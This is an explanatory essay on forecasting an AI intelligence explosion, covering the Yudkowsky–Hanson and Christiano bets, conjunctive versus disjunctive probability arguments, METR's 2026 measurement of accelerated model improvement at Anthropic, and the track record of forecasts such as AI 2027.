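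Payment was also a problem, since Yudkowsky expected to be dead if he was right. He had dealt with this in 2008, when a reader called "Unknown" commented under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. The reader predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky took $10 immediately and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened. The reader suggested that surviving for a week would be enough to win. Ignoring interest, the bet favoured the reader if the chance of winning was above 1 per cent.

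The two views also differ in how early people could test them. Four years of economic growth at 19 per cent, with no superintelligence, would be strong evidence for Christiano's view while there was still time to act on it. Equally strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view might not arrive until the jump itself. Ordinary growth until then fits his view, but it also fits a world in which no takeoff is coming.

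### Counting the steps

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, had a different objection to Yudkowsky's kind of reasoning. He argued in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) that predictions of a dangerous AI depend on many hidden assumptions, all of which have to be true. In his example, Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry or thirsty or needs a coffee machine. Having so many possible reasons makes a purchase sound likely, but she also needs money, and the supermarket has to be open.

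An event is conjunctive if it needs several conditions to all hold, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a conjunctive event can't be more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive event can't be less likely than its most likely one.

Yudkowsky had made a disjunctive case for a fast takeoff three years earlier, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He gave three reasons: computers might do the research that improves computers, small changes to a brain might bring large gains in ability, and an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He said that any one of these might, to some extent, be enough.

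Kruel was right that a list of routes can hide a shared requirement. Suppose each of the three routes has a 30 per cent chance of producing a fast takeoff. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Now suppose all three depend on an assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, such as that general intelligence can keep improving itself. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall if its chance is 60 per cent when the assumption is true and zero when it is false. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 per cent.

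A list of requirements can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In another post, Kruel wrote that explosive self-improvement had to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible, among other things. But anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible. Someone who gave each requirement a probability of 0.8 and multiplied them would get 0.51, when the correct answer is 0.8. Commenters on his 2011 post also pointed out that any claim can be rewritten as a conjunction or a disjunction, so calling a takeoff "conjunctive" does not by itself show that it is unlikely.

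Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates Yudkowsky's view of such calculations with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

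According to Arbital, people who make this mistake don't fully account for what they would have learned by the end of the earlier stages. They also overlook other routes to the outcome and avoid assigning any stage a probability close to 1, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky advised against ever using the method.

That goes too far, because the multiplication itself is valid. If a takeoff needs six steps, and each has a 0.8 chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, whether or not the steps are independent. Multiplying can give the wrong answer when a forecaster has judged each step separately, without assuming the earlier ones have happened. Six probabilities of 0.8 judged that way are compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 0.8, depending on how the steps are related.

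For example, suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that AI research is fairly easy, in which case each step has a 0.95 chance of success. Otherwise it is hard, and each step has a 0.35 chance. Every step still has an overall chance of 0.8, but each success makes it more likely that research is easy. After five successes, the chance that the sixth step succeeds is about 0.95.

| Assumption about the six steps | Chance of a takeoff |
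|---|---|
| Independent | 26% |
| Independent, plus a separate route with a 20% chance | 41% |
| Linked by how hard AI research is | 55% |
| Linked, plus the separate route | 64% |

Links between steps can also lower the result. If success in automating research alarmed governments, they might be more likely to restrict the next step, and the chance of a takeoff could be below 26 per cent. A forecaster who breaks a takeoff into steps therefore needs to consider, at each step, what the world would be like if all the earlier ones had happened.

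Kruel had a second objection, which better arithmetic would not resolve. He imagined reading a persuasive blog post about the dangers of particle accelerators and concluding that one had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the universe. He would be wrong by many orders of magnitude, even if he could find no fault in the argument. Persuasive reasoning about an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence until people have tested similar reasoning against results. This applies to arguments that a fast takeoff is impossible as well as to arguments that one is coming.

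### Using both methods

Both sides in 2008 used more than one method. Hanson's figure of less than 1 per cent can't come from counting past transitions, because there have been so few. By his own account, the winners took nearly everything when life began, but success was much more evenly spread in the farming and industrial revolutions. Counting only those two revolutions gives no takeovers in two cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in four. That isn't a serious forecast, but it shows that two cases are too few to support a figure below 1 per cent.

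To get below 1 per cent, Hanson also needed a reason to think that AI would resemble those revolutions. His reason was that information now leaks quickly between competitors, so rivals soon copy the leader. That mechanism could fail if a company kept its best systems secret, or if an AI improved faster than rivals could copy it.

Yudkowsky likewise needed past cases, including Moore's law and human evolution, to support his claims about mechanisms. His method gives good grounds for predicting the direction of a change's effect. It can also show which quantities matter, but their values have to come from data.

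The two methods work best when a forecaster uses the mechanism to decide what to measure in the past. A forecaster who extends Moore's law by the calendar predicts a doubling every two years, whoever does the research. If they use the same history to measure how many doublings each increase in research effort has produced, they can also predict what happens if the effort suddenly grows. That forecast depends less on human engineers continuing to do the work, but it can still fail, for instance if transistors reach a physical limit.

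The right weight for each method depends on how far ahead one is forecasting. Over the next few months, if companies keep doing research much as they do now, recent trends are probably a better guide than any theory of intelligence. For the period after AI takes over the research, trends over calendar time lose most of their value, and forecasters have to rely more on measured relationships between research effort and progress. Those relationships may change too, so forecasters should give a much wider range of possible outcomes.

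## What does measured acceleration of AI research show about an intelligence explosion?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct measurement of how AI research changes when AI does more of it. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An intelligence explosion would produce this speedup in its early stages, but so would automation that speeds up research once and then levels off. The finding should raise a forecaster's probability of an explosion only to the extent that it was more likely in the first case than in the second.

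### What METR measured

Anthropic invited METR to study its research from inside the company. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

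The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with their rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
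| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Spread across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the noise in one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

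The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models don't fit that account, and adding the most recent ones raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, had suggested that the jump might be temporary. It raised the possibility that Mythos was simply a larger model with more training compute than the trend, and that Anthropic might tune its models to its own benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It has a weaker case against benchmark tuning, and it acknowledges that Anthropic's models are near the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

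METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

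An outsider is therefore relying mainly on METR's judgement. That judgement could be biased, because METR depends on companies for access and one team member received, but declined, a job offer from Anthropic. But METR disclosed both facts, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that member's work. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

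### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if the pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Her argument has three steps, and each requires its own assumption.

The first step is to separate software from hardware. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover, improvements that get more out of the same compute. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow three times as fast as before to double the total growth rate, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If the multipliers used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they need to grow only 2.5 times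 as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, and that they combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, which here multiplies the square root of one by the square root of the other. If computing power stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

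The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce and the stock of chips keep growing at about their old rates. The help from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months it must be about tenfold, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

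She uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. This helps much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but each step magnifies errors in the one before. If progress has really accelerated by a factor of 1.4, as METR found with all developers included, and software used to supply half of the growth, the multipliers need to grow only 1.8 times as fast. The second step then gives about 3.2 times as much labour, compared with 9 times if progress has doubled. The result also depends heavily on labour's exponent in the formula. If the exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, Cotra's range of four to nine becomes 2.7 to 4.8, and if it is 0.3, the range becomes 10 to 39.

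A more serious objection is that the computing power for experiments may not have stayed on trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power, because researchers need to run tests to find out which of their ideas work. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to below 50 per cent.

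He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which multiplies labour to the power of 0.55 by research compute to the power of 0.45. If both inputs double relative to their old trends, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. Cotra's second step would also be weaker if computing power rose in line with labour, because progress two to three times as fast would then need only two to three times as much labour.

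Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, but the company's actual spending on experiments would be much better evidence. METR's confidence about training compute is not enough to establish that spending, because a company can spend more on experiments without spending more on its final training runs.

### Can researchers judge their own speed-up?

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This agreement is less impressive because people are not good at judging how much AI helps them.

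In METR's early 2025 study, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer when they used it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). In its February 2026 update, METR thought that developers were probably now faster with AI than without it, but its new experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably record the time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

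Anthropic's own surveys have similar problems. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, METR had concerns about the wording of the questions, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

A month earlier, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had examined a claim that Mythos had this effect. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Greenblatt called this very unlikely, but said that believing it would radically shorten his timelines. He had misjudged the trend himself, since,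 according to Mowshowitz, he expected overall progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

Measuring code output avoids relying on self-reports, but an increase in code doesn't translate directly into an equal increase in research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates what this implies for researchers' overall output, assuming they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding. In a Cobb-Douglas model, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when Kwa varies how easily code can substitute for other work, but falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

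All these figures depend on the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If half of the new code is padding, the increase is fourfold and the simple model gives a gain of exactly 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also did not accept his conclusion.

The spring estimate of 2 to 3 and the autumn estimates of 10 to 12 may not contradict each other, because the models had improved in between and Kwa counted only help with coding. But the gap is so large that the agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak evidence. Her method can give anything from about 3 to almost 40 with inputs that are hard to rule out. The benchmark scores are better evidence of acceleration than any of these reports, because they don't depend on people's impressions of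 their own productivity.

### Three links in the loop

Even a reliable tenfold figure would measure how much AI helps research now, and wouldn't show whether progress will keep accelerating once AI has taken over the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards short timelines, because AI was already much better at research than he had realised and was improving faster, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

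He divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large increase in useful labour.

The second link depends on whether computing power is a bottleneck. Davidson argues that labour has accelerated while computing power has not, yet progress has roughly doubled, which rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. A later bottleneck remains plausible, and he had always thought that version more likely. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so researchers can't discover them without bigger training runs. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against both worries,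 but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew along with labour, the past year was a much weaker test of this link than Davidson assumes.

He updated least on the third link. Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which offered easier gains than earlier methods, so a given amount of effort produced more progress than expected. This link trades off against the first, because anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the faster progress needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that progress has become easier.

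In the models based on Jones's law, the strengths of the three links multiply to give the returns to research, r. To use invented numbers, suppose each doubling of software quality brings 1.5 doublings of labour, each doubling of labour brings half a doubling of total effort, and each doubling of cumulative effort brings one doubling of software quality. Then r is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.75, and progress under full automation slows down. If the first link is 2.2 instead, r rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates. But if computing power then becomes scarce and the second link falls to 0.3, r drops to 0.66 and progress slows down again. So someone can be very impressed by the first link and still think, as Davidson does, that it "could go either way".

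He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, and he does not think society could handle that.

### Naam's objections and the replies

Six weeks before METR's report, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop is far too weak for an explosion. The best data then available, he wrote, implied that it would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expected AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but not to become superintelligent suddenly. His reasons included that real research is harder than benchmarks, that AI companies need exponentially growing resources to keep up their pace, and that he saw no sign of progress accelerating.

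METR's findings are most relevant to the last of these. A sceptic can still cite the estimate of 1.1, or the 1.4 for all developers, but it is no longer fair to say that the evidence shows "no sign of acceleration". Naam wrote without the most recent internal scores, which show the acceleration most clearly.

Naam's claim about resources is stronger. He suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain the existing pace, because progress keeps getting harder. Cotra's third step also assumes growing difficulty, but she concludes that AI must already be helping enormously, since the pace has risen anyway. Both could be right if AI labour is growing faster than the difficulty now and falls behind later.

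Naam's figure of five to ten is harder to accept. If the strength of his loop corresponds to r, the figure puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, while the published ranges compared earlier all start at 0.4 or higher. Tadepalli's model also gave about 0.1 with its lowest measure of efficiency growth, so Naam's figure is possible, but a forecaster would have to trust that measure over all the others. Naam said that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needed better data.

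A more durable objection is that benchmarks differ from real work. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how they relate to broader ability. One reader told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who use AI at work every day see nothing like the progress he describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agrees that AI is still worse than people at most jobs. He replies that AI research is an exception because, like mathematics, it has many measures of success that a computer can check, and that gains there lead to gains elsewhere. For example, researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models then proved useful for much else.

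Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that inventing a good measure is most of the work, because an AI can learn to score well on a bad one without getting better at what people care about. Patel offers several measures that would be hard to cheat, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped to fund, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mostly through filtering and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so an AI that had mastered their work might be able to as well.

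Some AI research has goals that a computer can check, which is a good reply to the claim that AI can't automate the research because the goals are too vague. It is weaker evidence that an explosion would follow. Researchers still have to train a model to find out whether an idea worked, and the next idea may be harder to find than the last.

### How far should the evidence move a credence?

A forecaster can combine these considerations by multiplying odds. Suppose her credence in an intelligence explosion was 0.40 before the report, which is odds of 2 to 3. If she thinks METR's findings were twice as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, her odds become 4 to 3 and her credence rises to 0.57. If she thinks they were only 1.3 times as likely, her odds become 2.6 to 3 and her credence rises to 0.46.

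The main reason to choose a low ratio is that handing research tasks over to AI causes acceleration whether r is above or below 1. While people still do part of the research, each task they hand over speeds up the rest. This source of acceleration ends when no tasks are left to hand over, and r determines what happens only after that. A company halfway through the process could therefore double its pace of research in either case.

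But some of the scenarios without an explosion have become less credible. Suppose the forecaster thinks that scarce computing power would have made a doubling practically impossible in a third of them, and that in the rest a doubling was as likely as it would be if an explosion were coming. The findings are then 1.5 times as likely if an explosion is coming, and her credence rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A credence close to 0.50 seems reasonable for a reader who accepts METR's judgement, and a somewhat lower one for a reader who shares Tadepalli's suspicion about computing power.

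A surprising result does not by itself justify a larger update about an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, a result that had a less than 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive earlier forecast. If such a result had a 4 per cent chance in a world heading for an explosion and a 2 per cent chance otherwise, it would be twice as likely in the first world, and would support an explosion just as much as a result with chances of 80 and 40 per cent. A very surprising result shows that something was wrong with the forecaster's model, but the mistake may be about how soon AI would become useful for research rather than what happens afterwards.

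The same evidence can support a much larger update about timelines. Someone with a 0.40 credence that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 might think METR's findings are four times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't. Her credence would then rise to 0.73, while her credence that an intelligence explosion would follow automation would rise only to about 0.50.

She should also avoid counting the report more than once. Cotra, Davidson, and Lifland and colleagues all revised their views in response to it in the week after METR published it. If she doubled her odds once for the report and once for each of two of these reactions, her credence would go from 0.40 to 0.84 based on one investigation at one company. The commentators' new arguments, such as Davidson's about bottlenecks, do add something, but their agreement is not independent confirmation.

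### What would be better evidence

The most useful evidence would be whether the pace keeps rising. If automation gives a one-off boost, the pace should level off, perhaps at two or three times the old one. In an explosion, it should keep rising even though computing power grows no faster than before. Detecting a further rise would require either a large change or a more precise measurement. If the next estimate is 3, with the same proportional uncertainty as the present one, its confidence interval will be about 2.4 to 4.4, which overlaps with the current interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An estimate of 4 would have an interval of about 3.2 to 5.9, which doesn't overlap with the current one.

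Even a continued rise would be ambiguous until AI did nearly all of the research, because further automation could still be causing it. Measuring the links separately would help sooner. A monthly record of how much computing power Anthropic gave to experiments, which the company presumably already has, would do much to settle the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR. If experiments received no more computing power than under the old trend while progress doubled, the second link is stronger than many economists expected. If they received several times more, much of the acceleration came from the extra computing power, and a software explosion looks less likely.

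Figures from other companies would show whether the acceleration comes from using capable AI or from something particular to Anthropic. It would help if these companies, like Anthropic, let outsiders see their unreleased models, since public releases can lag behind internal work and come in jumps.

Evidence from outside benchmarks would also be valuable. In August 2026 two METR researchers, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had raised the rate of discovery. A count of discoveries has no maximum score and is harder to tune a model for than a benchmark. But the count also depends on how many problems people try and how much they spend on each, so unless someone records that effort, readers can't tell whether a rise reflects better AI or more effort.

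The index behind METR's estimate may become less useful when it matters most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Gains on a test shrink as scores near the maximum, as they did on MMLU, so a real acceleration could look like a slowdown. Benchmark developers would need to add harder tasks before models reach the top of the old ones, and test the same models on both sets for a while so that the two scales can be joined.

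## How accurate have forecasts been, and how far do forecasters disagree?

The record of past forecasts also helps show how far to trust a new one. In a famous 1960 forecast, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. As Li and colleagues recount, they chose a hyperbola, on which population doubles each time half the remaining time to a fixed date passes, so that it becomes infinite on that date. They put the date at Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day.

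### Why a good fit failed

The curve stayed close to the actual population for a long time. The table compares rounded figures for the actual population with a hyperbola that ends on that date and is set to match the 3 billion people of 1960.

| Year | Hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.9 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.6 billion | 6.2 billion |
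| 2010 | 12.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 31 billion | 7.9 billion |

Thirty years after the forecast, the curve was still less than 5 per cent out, but the growth rate had shown much earlier that the forecast was going wrong. The hyperbola required growth to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell.

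For most of history, more people produced more ideas, better techniques produced more food, and more food kept more children alive. More food no longer led to similar population growth once families in richer countries, and later in most others, chose to have fewer children. Data from before that change could not show how population would behave after it, however closely the curve fitted them.

Models of an intelligence explosion have a similar weakness, because they extend relationships from years when people did the research. But population growth really had sped up for centuries when von Foerster made his forecast, and the number of people rose by about three-quarters between 1960 and 1990. He was wrong about how long the acceleration would last, so his failure is not evidence that acceleration is always an illusion.

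### The record of *AI 2027*

The best-documented forecast of an AI takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within months, all during 2027.

A pseudonymous critic called titotal soon found problems in the model behind the dates. In one version, each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, was assumed to take 10 per cent less time than the last, so all the doublings together take no more than ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take people an hour or a second. Because the starting point barely affects the date, the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

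The team agreed that a graph it had publicised did not represent the model's typical output. It also dropped one of its arguments for an accelerating trend, accepted that two parts of the forecast did not fit together well, and paid titotal $500.

The faulty graph affects how accurate the forecast appears. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory the model actually produced, which makes the forecast look almost exactly right. They had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph, which makes the forecast look much too fast.

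The *AI 2027* team estimated that, across all their numerical predictions, progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 per cent after more data came in. The pace varied widely between predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

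The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of the grades required judgement. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories puts progress at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and taking the median puts it at 84 per cent, though Lifland and Kokotajlo trust these figures less and explain why. They did publish the predictions in advance and the grades in a spreadsheet, which is more than most forecasters of takeoff have done. But all the graded predictions concern the period before a takeoff. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 at the earliest, so the 2025 results could not test what would happen after it.

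### Forecasts that keep moving

The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model had. The team defines this milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The table shows the two forecasters' median dates for it from December 2025 onward.

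| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of this movement came from new measurements and some from changes of judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), for example, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

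*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when coding would be automated in three ways, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. All three gave similar dates, and by August the team felt "somewhat more confident". But all three fed into the same model of AI progress, so they could agree even if the rest of the model were wrong.

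A simpler calculation from the same update shows how sensitive the dates are to its inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that full automation would correspond to 20 times, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date becomes late 2027. If AI instead made coding only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date becomes spring 2030.

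The three authors, who had worked on the same model with the same data, also differed by up to forty years over how late full coding automation could plausibly come. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Brendan Halstead's ended in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070.

### Filtering a model on a surprise

Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance, and it came five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later largely because the team expected less acceleration before full automation, so *AI 2027*, though older and much criticised, had been more accurate on this point.

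The team responded partly by filtering its model, a Monte Carlo simulation. It kept the original ranges, selected only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at what happened next in those futures. This is a standard way to update a model on an observation. The team also compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
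|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up for each point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |

The team defines a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as a system that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than compete without. All the authors now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 per cent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

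The filtered result deserves the most caution. If a model produces 10,000 futures and gives an observation a 4 per cent chance, at most 400 pass the filter, and in those several quantities took unusual values together. In the typical future that passes, AI had research judgement as good as a median human researcher's by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training on its own. If the model left out the real cause of the acceleration, the filter would keep futures that match the observation for the wrong reasons.

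The forecast moved later when the team also required futures to match a second observation, an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, because most of the futures that matched the first had been growing faster than the second implied. The filter also treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it precisely. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, and Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. A forecaster who shares these doubts should filter on a range of values, which would keep many slower futures.

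The simpler methods don't depend on the full model, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, so an error in its measurements or reporting would affect several rows of the table. The team calls its analysis of what went wrong "highly preliminary".

### What one surprise is worth

Suppose one forecaster had given the acceleration a 4 per cent chance and another had given it 20 per cent. Once it happens, someone who had trusted them equally should trust the second five times as much as the first, because 0.20 is five times 0.04. That means putting 83 per cent of their trust in the second forecaster and 17 per cent in the first.

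A long record can outweigh one surprise. If the first forecaster had given a 90 per cent chance to each of ten earlier events, the second had given 75 per cent, and all ten had happened, each event would favour the first forecaster by 1.2 to 1. Together they would favour her by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, slightly more than the surprise counted against her. But if the ten events were all scores of the same new AI model, they would be closer to one event than ten, and the surprise would carry relatively more weight.

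The Brier score, the usual way to score forecasts, understates the importance of such surprises. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When an unlikely event happens, a forecast of 4 per cent scores 0.92 and one of 0.4 per cent scores 0.99, even though the event should shift the odds tenfold towards the first forecaster. A logarithmic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened, reflects this tenfold difference. It suits questions about takeoff better, because people disagree so much about how small the small probabilities are.

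Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 and early 2022, Christiano put the probability at less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at more than 16. A Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky won, and the result should at least double the odds given to his view over Christiano's.

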